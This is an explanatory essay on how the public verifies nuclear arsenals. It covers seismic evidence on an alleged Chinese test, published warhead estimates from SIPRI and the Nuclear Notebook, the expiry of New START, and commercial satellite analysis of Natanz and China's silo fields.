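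Outside experts have not determined whether the event was a nuclear test. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but said an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said a nuclear explosion with this signal might have a yield of tens of tonnes in solid rock, or hundreds of tonnes and perhaps a kiloton in a large cavity. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

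Kitov searched three days of the network's recordings for faint signals resembling those of past events in the region and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with a history of seismic activity, and their timing suggested that they came from mining and other industry. Kitov considered the only one in the network's official bulletin too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. Analysts had not checked the others by hand, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a nuclear explosion.

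Washington may have other intelligence, though Yeaw declined to say whether it does. Secret evidence could justify Washington's confidence, but it can't persuade China's other critics or give China reason to think those critics know more than the public recordings show.

### Data and decisions

The allegation fits Gallagher's history well. The shared recordings make a large, unmuffled explosion very unlikely, but governments still have to judge how much a smaller one would matter. The National Academy thought tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and tests of up to a kiloton could improve weapon designs. China has officially conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China would probably learn more from each new one. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, likewise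 leaves the acceptable level of risk to political and military judgement.

Still, shared data can settle some questions before politicians act. Nobody can now seriously argue, as Romney did in 1959, that hundreds of earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. The threat of detection also limits what a secretive government can try, since it must keep its tests very small or try to muffle them, which is difficult. These gains lasted through several changes of policy, although governments had to choose to build the network and must keep paying for it.

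Some of the newest evidence comes from the United States alone. On 30 September 2026, it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a muffled nuclear explosion. If the United States keeps the results secret, it may become more confident in its own judgement without giving China any reason to agree.

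Inspectors at the site might find radioactive gas or signs of a cavity, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported in November that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising in Namibia for such an inspection.

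## SIPRI, The Military Balance and published warhead estimates

Governments pay for the test-ban network, and in the missile and troop talks they did the counting themselves. Independent institutes also count weapons and publish figures that anyone can read. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing all consult the same figures, and each knows that the others do, they might share an estimate of each side's weapons without any of them having to declare its own.

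### Three publishers

The Swedish parliament founded the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1966, and the Swedish government still provides much of its money. Its yearbook covers nuclear forces, arms transfers and military spending. According to SIPRI (2026), it uses open sources. Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance in 1966, but it joined NATO in 2024, which may make SIPRI look less neutral to the Russian government.

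The International Institute for Strategic Studies, founded in London in 1958, has published *The Military Balance* since 1959. The book lists each country's troops, units and major weapons. The institute asks governments for information but makes its own judgements. Its income comes from publications, members, conferences, and grants from governments, companies and foundations.

The Nuclear Notebook has been a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1987. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington write it, with money from individual donors and American foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation. Its latest estimate for China is *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compare government statements, footage of military parades, commercial satellite images and other researchers' work, and talk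 privately to officials when they can. Their table *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* gives coordinates, so a sceptical reader can look at the same bases.

Two members of the Notebook team also write SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces, *World nuclear forces*, and they say that its tables summarise their work for the Notebook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Both publications put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, but because the figures come from the same work, their agreement does not independently confirm the estimate.

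### How 620 Chinese warheads are counted

China has never said how many nuclear weapons it has, and it stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. The Notebook team therefore starts with launchers, which are easier to see, and works out how many warheads China would need to arm them. The figures below come from Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, with some rows combined.

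| Weapon | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | One-third have a nuclear role, with one warhead each | 100 |
| DF-5A and DF-5C, in silos | 11 | One warhead each | 11 |
| DF-5B, in silos | 12 | Five each | 60 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG, on trucks | 104 | One each | 104 |
| DF-31B, in new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will eventually assign to them | 150 |
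| DF-41, on trucks | 28 | Three each | 84 |
| JL-3, on submarines | 72 | One each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | One each | 20 |
| Weapons about to enter service | – | Some warheads already made | 19 |
| **Total** | **867** | | **620** |

Even the launcher counts are partly guesswork. The team estimated the number of DF-41s from the garages at their bases. The figure of 300 DF-26 launchers matches the Pentagon's, which may include launchers for bases still under construction. The Pentagon counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, while the Notebook counts 475.

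Estimators then decide which launchers have a nuclear role. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some analysts think crews can swap the two in the field. If half the launchers had a nuclear role instead of a third, the total would rise by 50.

The total depends just as much on how many warheads each missile is assumed to carry. If every DF-41 carried one warhead instead of three, the total would fall by 56. In 2023, the head of US Strategic Command suggested that the DF-31A could carry several warheads, although earlier American reports had implied that it carried only one. The Notebook kept its assumption of one. A second warhead on every truck-mounted DF-31 would add 104 to the total.

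The new silos are the largest source of doubt. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues studied images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though they may have missed it. The forces they could see did not account for the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads unless they assigned up to 160 warheads to the silos. The table includes 150 for the silos, largely because the Pentagon's total seems too high to explain without them. Without these and the last 19, the estimate would be 451.

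The published figure is therefore partly an American government figure, which the researchers have tested for plausibility but not confirmed. They themselves warn that reports that build on one another's estimates can create an echo chamber, and that the American government seldom publishes its evidence.

Estimates of nuclear material provide a separate check on warhead estimates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The Notebook team thinks this could be enough for about 1,000 warheads. That is a rough upper limit, not a count of the warheads China has made.

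Changing one assumption at a time in these examples gives totals for China from 451 to 724 warheads. Even the highest is far below the military stockpiles of the United States, with about 3,700 warheads, and Russia, with about 4,400. But the range is too wide to show whether China added 20 warheads in 2025, as SIPRI's figures suggest, or none.

### Three thousand warheads, and other mistakes

In 2011, Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Most published estimates at the time were in the low hundreds. Karber's students had spent years collecting Chinese television footage, online posts and satellite images of a huge network of tunnels that China's missile force had built. The tunnels were real, but their existence did not establish how many warheads they held. Critics traced some of the evidence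 for high numbers to an internet post from the 1990s.

The plutonium estimate is a better test because it does not depend on seeing into the tunnels. China has made little or no plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s, so its stock was roughly the same in 2011 as in 2023. A stock of 2.9 tonnes would provide less than one kilogram for each of 3,000 warheads, compared with almost three kilograms each for 1,000 warheads, the Notebook's ceiling.

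American intelligence agencies had also made high forecasts. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China had 150 to 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999, it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists had halved its own estimate of China's stockpile in the mid-2000s, to about 200.

China's arsenal then did grow, and anyone who had learned from these episodes to discount every warning about Chinese expansion would have been badly wrong after 2020. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add roughly 80 to 95 a year, although the Pentagon said production had slowed in 2024. The Pentagon's earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035 seems to have simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, and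 it has not repeated that forecast since 2022.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, makes the opposite criticism of the Notebook. It argues that the Federation and others have considerably understated China's warhead technology, relying on a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who says he had unique access to Chinese test data. Lighter warheads would make it easier to fit several on one missile. But the Notebook team already uses Zhang's earlier work, and evidence that China can build lighter warheads does not show how many it has put on its missiles.

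Estimates are easier to check when a government releases data. The first Trump administration stopped publishing the number of American warheads dismantled each year. The Biden administration later released the missing figures for 2018 to 2020, which were much lower than researchers had assumed, with only 184 warheads dismantled in 2020. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's total at about 4,600 warheads, some 200 more than SIPRI's estimate, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer. SIPRI revises its figures every year and says that each new set replaces the old ones, so a change from one yearbook to the next may reflect new information rather than new weapons.

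### The right number of missiles, the wrong accuracy

Counting weapons correctly may not be enough if rivals misjudge what the weapons can do. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, compared American intelligence estimates from the 1970s and 1980s with Soviet records that became available after the Cold War. The records are Vitalii Kataev's papers, which are now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

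American intelligence had the numbers about right. Kataev's papers list 1,416 land-based intercontinental missiles for 1979. Eighteen of these were orbital weapons, which the Soviet Union was about to retire. Without them the total is 1,398, the number of launchers that Moscow declared with the SALT II treaty that June.

The estimates of accuracy were much worse. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974, American agencies put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. An outside panel known as Team B argued in 1976 that the agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union, and later estimates used about 400 metres. According to the Soviet records, the true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy and the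 later ones overstated it further.

The Soviet Union began testing improved versions in 1977. American analysts estimated their radius at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners, using flight-test results, put it at 350 to 430 metres.

This difference had large consequences because a missile silo is a small, hard target. A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a silo as 1 − 0.5^(R²/C²), where R is the distance at which the explosion can destroy the silo and C is the accuracy radius. Suppose two warheads would have an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo if C were 250 metres. If C is really 400 metres, with the same R, their chance is about 47 percent.

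In 1981, American intelligence reported that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached this capability in 1991. By then, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped to justify new American missiles. Soviet leaders denied that they wanted the ability to strike first, but they did not release the test results that would have supported their denial.

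Independent researchers could not have corrected the mistake at the time. Podvig notes that earlier publications on these questions took most of their relevant data from American sources.

### Why military budgets are harder to compare

China announced a defence budget of about $230 billion for 2022. For the same year, *The Military Balance* gave $242 billion and SIPRI $292 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, later estimated $711 billion, about three times the official figure.

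Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. SIPRI adds spending outside the official defence budget, such as that on the paramilitary police and some military research. Eaglen added further items and adjusted for China's lower wages and prices.

The choice of exchange rate can matter even more. Suppose China spends 700 billion yuan on its forces. If a dollar costs seven yuan on the currency market, that is $100 billion. But if four yuan buy as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States, the same forces would cost $175 billion at American prices. The market rate is better for valuing imported parts, while the rate based on domestic prices is better for soldiers' pay. Analysts lack a complete set of prices for Chinese missiles and warships, so they usually have to use a conversion rate calculated for the wider economy.

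A budget is also a poor measure of what a country can do now. A country can still fight with ships it bought 20 years ago, though their purchase isn't part of this year's spending, and money it spends on research may produce nothing for a decade.

Military budgets proved an awkward basis for limits at the United Nations. In 1973, the General Assembly backed a Soviet proposal for the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by 10 percent. UN experts then worked on ways to compare the budgets, and in 1980 the UN introduced a standard reporting form, but the cuts never happened. Better accounting would probably not have saved the proposal, because the other four permanent members had not supported it. Still, they could also fairly object that nobody knew what 10 percent of Soviet military spending was.

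### Who uses the figures?

The arms negotiators described so far relied on governments' own data. Published estimates are more common in the debate around such agreements. The World Bank takes its data on military spending from SIPRI, and the UN Secretary-General used SIPRI's world total in a 2025 report on the cost of rising military budgets. The House of Commons Library draws on SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists when it briefs British members of parliament on nuclear weapons. Journalists use warhead estimates too. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explained China's reluctance to accept limits by comparing its more than 600 warheads with the more than 5,000 that the United States and Russia are each believed to have.

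The Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook is some evidence that people on both sides of a political divide can use the same figures. SIPRI began producing it in 1993 with the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Russia* (Baranovsky and Kaliadine, 2001) collects the chapters that Russian authors added to the translated text. In the preface, IMEMO's director wrote that politicians, lawmakers and diplomats regularly used the yearbook. He was praising his own institute's product, so this is weak evidence that officials relied on it.

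The added chapters, which covered subjects such as Russia's defence budget and its view of arms treaties, are more informative. In a chapter in the 1999 edition, Aleksei Arbatov called NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia a clear act of aggression. The two institutes kept publishing together through what he considered the worst crisis with the West since the early 1960s. A reader in Moscow could take the weapons data from SIPRI and the interpretation from a Russian author. In Lewis's terms, the two sides had a public basis but no shared standard for interpreting it.

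The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association in Beijing publishes a Chinese translation of the yearbook, but the government is more guarded. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's claims exaggerated, but according to Kristensen and colleagues, they have neither denied nor properly acknowledged building the silo fields. In February 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would not join disarmament negotiations for now because its nuclear strength was by no means on the same level as that of the United States or Russia. This argument relies on the gap in the published figures. Yet Beijing has not confirmed any of those figures, whereas Soviet negotiators at least accepted or corrected the numbers they heard.

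Rough figures stop being useful when states bargain over warhead numbers, as in a conversation President Trump has described. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits. That morning, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building warheads, China asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his.

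Trump did not say which warheads China meant. SIPRI estimates that the United States has 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and another 1,342 that are retired and awaiting dismantlement. If retired warheads counted, Washington could meet two-thirds of the demand by dismantling them, which it already plans to do. If they did not, its stockpile would fall to 1,700, still almost three times China's. Leaders can discuss a cut in round numbers without settling which warheads count, but their negotiators would need a baseline, and China would have to provide or accept a figure for its own warheads.

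### What ended with New START

The United States and Russia had such a baseline until recently. Their New START treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*, they also exchanged a complete set of data every six months and about 2,000 notifications a year. Nearly all of this was classified, but the treaty's declarations gave researchers some official totals to check their estimates against.

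Most of this information stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections were halted during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, its limits ended too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* also describes the less visible loss of the commission where the two countries could raise questions about compliance, and of a promise dating back to 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means.

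Published estimates can replace a little of what New START provided. Researchers can still count silos, submarines and bombers, and they would probably notice a large new missile base. As in the SALT years, they are much less likely to notice extra warheads going onto existing missiles. Under New START, inspectors could check for these by choosing a missile and counting the warheads on it.

Kristensen and Korda's figures for Russia now depend heavily on old information. Russia's land-based missiles can carry 1,092 of the warheads in its stockpile, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that only 892 are on them. For submarines, the figures are 928 and 704. They count the other 424 warheads as stored because they assume Russia's deployed forces are still close to what it reported under the treaty. That assumption was reasonable in January 2026, when the treaty's limits still applied, but it will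 become less reasonable each year.

Russia and the United States could both add warheads without building new launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles, twice the number implied by SIPRI's tables, and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

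Governments have better sources than the public. Even without inspections, American intelligence judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may briefly have gone slightly over it. But Russia has no reason to accept that judgement, and outsiders cannot test it.

The researchers are also losing official data from other countries. Britain stopped disclosing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. China has not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium since 2017. As governments disclose less, published estimates become more important but less reliable, because official disclosures were among the best evidence behind them.

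Before the treaty expired, Moscow offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but Washington never accepted it. In August 2026, Kommersant reported that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that a Russian source saw no point in making new proposals.

If talks resume, both sides may refuse inspectors. Researchers at the Federation and Princeton University have proposed an agreement in which states would use satellites to check one another's launchers and bombers. Such a treaty would probably have to limit launchers, as SALT did, and leave the warheads inside them uncounted.

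## Commercial satellite images and open-source analysts in nonproliferation

The Notebook's researchers rely heavily on photographs from satellite companies. During SALT, only governments had pictures this sharp, and they kept them secret. Commercial satellites began to offer comparable images around 2000. Since then, people outside government have been able to look at a suspected weapons site, publish the picture and let others check their interpretation. Their work is part of open-source intelligence, analysis based on material anyone can obtain. A published image is closer to public evidence than the missile figures American delegates read out in SALT, because every government can see it and knows the others can too.

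### What the satellites can show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel represents. This is about 30 centimetres in the sharpest commercial images, three metres in daily images from the company Planet Labs, and ten metres in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The shelter over a Chinese silo under construction is about 70 metres long, which would be seven pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and 23 in one of Planet's. The shaft underneath may be only six metres wide. It would be 20 pixels across in the sharpest images but only two in Planet's, where it would be easy to miss.

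The time between images matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes a silo at Jilantai, a missile training area in northern China. Workers began preparing the site in July 2019, were digging the shaft by early August and put a shelter over it in September. Someone who bought an image every few months could have seen only the shelter. Planet has more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the world's land once a day, although clouds often block the view.

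Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. They send out radio pulses and record how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Rodgers and Comstock compared six years of radar images of Pickaxe Mountain, an Iranian site, to find where and when construction took place. Radar can also reveal a little of what lies under a thin cover. When a company imaged one of the Chinese shelters with radar in July 2021, analysts could make out activity in the middle, where they expected the shaft to be, but little detail.

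Near-infrared images show where digging has damaged plants. Thermal infrared images show heat from roofs or cooling water, which can help an analyst judge whether a reactor is running, but they are usually much less sharp than ordinary images.

None of these instruments can photograph a building's purpose. Analysts compare a site with facilities they already understand, follow the order in which builders add each part and look for details that an innocent explanation would not predict. A fence and a new road prove little, since many factories have both. Usually the analysts also need other information, such as purchasing records or a tip about where to look. (They now study AI data centres in much the same way.)

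### Natanz, 2002

The tip about Natanz came from an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) recounts a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, at which the group named two secret sites in central Iran, Natanz and Arak, and described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, used the exiles' rough description of the location to search a satellite company's archive. It found an image of Natanz from 16 September and released it through CNN on 12 December. The institute thought the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant but could be an enrichment plant, probably one using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors or bombs. According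 to the Arms Control Association, the institute based its conclusions about Arak on interpreting the photograph of that site, but its conclusions about Natanz also drew on "other sources".

Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared the September image with one from the following February. The main features were two underground halls that Iran was building, each about 190 by 170 metres, with very thick walls. The entrance tunnel seemed to have a shape that would protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the halls could hold some 50,000 centrifuges, allowing about one square metre of floor for each.

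The same estimate shows why even a perfect image could not have shown what Iran intended. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. At up to five units per centrifuge, the plant could provide up to 250,000 units a year. Iran would have needed about 600,000 to fuel the reactors it was planning, so the size of the halls was consistent with its claim that it wanted reactor fuel. But 10,000 units a year, 4 percent of that capacity, would be enough for three bombs.

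Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, visited Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) confirms that Natanz was an enrichment plant and that Iran planned to install over 50,000 centrifuges there. The visit was good confirmation of the institute's December identification but weaker support for the estimate of 50,000, because Albright and Hinderstein published that estimate three weeks after Iran had given the IAEA its own figure.

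The American government had known about the plant well before any of this. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, pieced together the sequence in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) from reports by the journalist Mark Hibbs. American intelligence had spent about a year strengthening its suspicions, partly with its own satellites. Around the middle of 2002, it gave the IAEA the exact coordinates, and IAEA staff looked at the sites on commercial images. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, dates the American briefing to nearly three months before the press conference. Lewis believes someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong.

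Publicity still made a difference. According to the IAEA's report, ElBaradei asked Iran's vice-president in September 2002 to confirm what the media had reported in August. The report does not mention the American briefing. The press conference probably let him raise the subject without exposing his source. The photographs then made it easier for the US government to comment publicly. A State Department spokesman had refused to comment in August because the accusations involved intelligence. In December, with the pictures on television, another spokesman, Richard Boucher, said Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site", according to the Acronym Institute.

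However, the photographs did not show a violation. Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not require Iran to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the Arms Control Association notes that constructing the buildings and centrifuges had not broken the agreement. The violation the IAEA reported in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 without declaring it. Inspectors established what had happened to the uranium by questioning officials, weighing containers and taking samples.

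The disclosure of Natanz led to changes in inspection. On 26 February 2003, Iran agreed to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, a rule the IAEA's board had wanted since 1992. In September, the IAEA (2003) credited "intensive inspection activities" with giving it a better but still incomplete understanding of the programme. In October, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. The disclosure was probably not the only reason, since the American army had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq. Iran stopped applying the early-notice rule in 2007.

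### Yumen and Hami, 2021

Analysts found China's new silo fields without a tip-off because they knew what to look for. Earlier images of Jilantai had shown silo shafts before workers covered them with shelters. Decker Eveleth, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, was searching Planet's images of north-western China when he found similar shelters in the desert near Yumen. He and his colleagues counted 119 nearly identical construction sites, about three kilometres apart. Where there was no shelter, they could see workers digging a round pit. The Washington Post made the discovery public on 30 June 2021 in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos* (Warrick, 2021).

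On 26 July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second silo field near Hami, 380 kilometres north-west of Yumen, where they expected about 110 silos. Yeni Şafak reported that building was at an early stage, with shelters over at least 14 sites. The analysts' July report gives early March 2021 as the start of construction, while their September article (Kristensen and Korda, 2021) gives February. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third field, in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August.

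The Global Times (2021), a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported on 27 July that some people in China had suggested the structures might be the foundations of wind turbines. The idea had some basis. Turbines need large concrete bases, and a heated shelter helps concrete to set in a desert where winter temperatures fall below −25°C. Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?* reports that an imagery analyst, James Lewis, found a wind farm being built around the silos. Some American missile silos also have turbines close by.

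Later images made the turbine explanation very hard to defend. By late 2021, workers had removed the shelters from at least 29 sites at Yumen. Underneath, the Federation's analysts saw what appeared to be a silo hatch on a raised mound, with small support buildings and a road wide enough for missile trucks to turn. The sites at Jilantai had the same features, and a photograph of one site seemed to show a crane loading a missile. The analysts had also found a group of real turbine sites elsewhere that at first looked like a silo field. In sharper images, the structures were much smaller and had no domes.

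The Pentagon said in its 2023 report on China's armed forces that the three fields had at least 300 silos, which agrees with the Federation's 2021 estimate of about 300. This match is better confirmation than the agreement between published warhead totals, because the American government has its own satellites and silos are easy to count. The counts do not show how many of the silos have missiles. Jeffrey Lewis, who worked with Eveleth on the images, thought China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, as American planners had once proposed to do.

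China's foreign ministry did not answer the Washington Post's questions about the silo fields. In January 2022 Fu Cong, who ran the ministry's arms control department, denied only the broader claim that China was dramatically expanding its nuclear forces. Liu and Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese military observers had dismissed the first discovery, arguing that silos were obsolete and too vulnerable. Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of the Global Times, advised the government to say nothing and let the Western media use their imagination. He considered this uncertainty part of nuclear deterrence.

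The discovery brought no inspections and no negotiations on silos. The US government called the build-up "concerning" the day after the first story, according to DW's *US expresses alarm over China nuclear buildup* (2021). The Federation urged Washington to seek talks in response, but feared that military planners would assume the worst. In January 2023, US Strategic Command told Congress that China now had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States. That count included empty silos. American planners would have known about the silos without Eveleth, so his discovery probably affected the public debate more than military planning.

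### Who learned something new?

In both cases, the public learned something that American intelligence already knew. A Pentagon spokesman would not discuss the Yumen images but pointed out that officials had warned about new silos before. After the Hami report, Strategic Command said the public had discovered, for the second time in two months, what the command had been saying all along.

Governments without good satellites were the most likely to learn something from the commercial images of Natanz. Some of them sat on the IAEA's 35-member board, which had to decide what to do about Iran. They could use the images to judge an American accusation without relying on American intelligence. The IAEA also used commercial images to check what Washington had told it.

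The United States and China each learned little from the images about what the other knew, since China must have assumed that American satellites would notice more than a hundred 70-metre domes in an open desert. China has not acknowledged what the images show, and a photograph can't commit it to a figure the way the 1979 declaration committed the Soviet Union.

### Can publicity weaken the rules?

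The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations can do harm. Many governments obey a rule partly because they think most others do. If exposure shows that cheating is more common than they believed, they may cheat too. A government that wants to protect the rule may therefore have good reason to keep evidence of a violation secret.

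In the worked example, a state restrains itself if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose a government believes that one in ten members of a treaty cheats secretly, and that its rival is as likely to cheat as any other member. It is then 90 percent confident that the rival will comply, so it complies too. Exposures of other members later convince it that the true figure is one in four. Its confidence falls to 75 percent, and it starts a weapons programme, although it has learned nothing new about the rival.

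The effect of exposure depends on what governments already believed. A government that already suspected a quarter of the members of cheating has no reason to become more pessimistic, and may be reassured that somebody noticed. Exposure can also deter cheating by showing that secret programmes are hard to hide. The Natanz case does not show which effect is stronger. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly build a bomb if Iran did. This resembles the reaction that Carnegie and Carson fear, but he was talking about an Iranian bomb, not an undeclared plant, and a government might well learn of its neighbour's bomb without satellite analysts.

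The main argument for open evidence is that it lets third parties judge an accusation for themselves. On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of what he said were Iraqi chemical weapons bunkers. Other governments largely had to trust his captions, which were wrong. A nonproliferation regime may lose support if powerful states make accusations that nobody else can check.

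Carnegie and Carson's later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), argues that governments often withhold evidence because it would reveal how they got it, but that they can share it confidentially with an international organisation able to keep secrets and investigate. Washington did roughly this when it briefed the IAEA on Natanz. Commercial images also reduce the problem, since publishing one reveals nothing about a spy satellite.

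### Misread and faked images

Third parties can also be misled if analysts misread the images. One of Powell's photographs showed a truck that he described as a decontamination vehicle, a sign of chemical weapons. It could just as well have been a firefighting tanker, which any ammunition depot might have. In 2005, an American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that American satellites had started to photograph suspected chemical sites more often, so analysts may have seen more activity only because they had more pictures.

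Comparing a site with a known design can also mislead. In 2011, the Associated Press reported that a complex at Hasakah in Syria seemed to match plans that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya for a centrifuge plant. Researchers and journalists soon traced the site's history and concluded that it was a cotton-spinning mill.

Such errors are likely when analysts search many sites for something rare. Suppose one of 1,000 large industrial buildings is a secret enrichment plant, and 90 percent of such plants and 1 percent of ordinary factories share a set of visual features. About 11 buildings will have those features, and about ten of them will be ordinary factories. At Yumen, by contrast, the analysts had more than a hundred matching sites and could watch what happened next. The Federation still warned about confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's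 first idea.

Anyone who publishes a satellite image can also lie about it. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite images to support its claim that Ukraine was responsible. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that some of the ministry's images were weeks older than it had said. Artificial intelligence has made it easier to alter satellite images. In June 2026, the Israeli news site ynet reported that manipulated satellite images and decoy targets had both been used in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran.

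Reporters also found a way to check suspect pictures during that war. Iran had released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on military sites belonging to the United States and its partners. Reporters at the Washington Post laid them over older high-resolution images from Planet and recent, less sharp European ones, and the Iranian pictures appeared genuine. Using all three sources, the reporters found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American sites, far more than the U.S. government had acknowledged. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), which describes this work, notes that Planet's newer images would have given the reporters full confidence in the result, but Planet had stopped supplying them.

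### Washington's hold on the supply

Since 1992, American satellite companies have needed a licence that allows the government to order them to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in enough detail. In 2020, the government promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary.

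In 2026, the American government made a request instead. On 6 March, a few days into the American and Israeli air campaign, Planet announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states and Iraq for four days. On 11 March, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April, it stopped supplying images of the region indefinitely to comply with the government's request (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It made exceptions case by case. Vantor, another large American supplier, also limited access but said it was following its own policy.

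The official worry was that Iran would use the images to find targets. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had its own sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, thought a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem because forces move. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. In the first days of the war, commercial images had helped reporters show that the United States had probably bombed a school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this.

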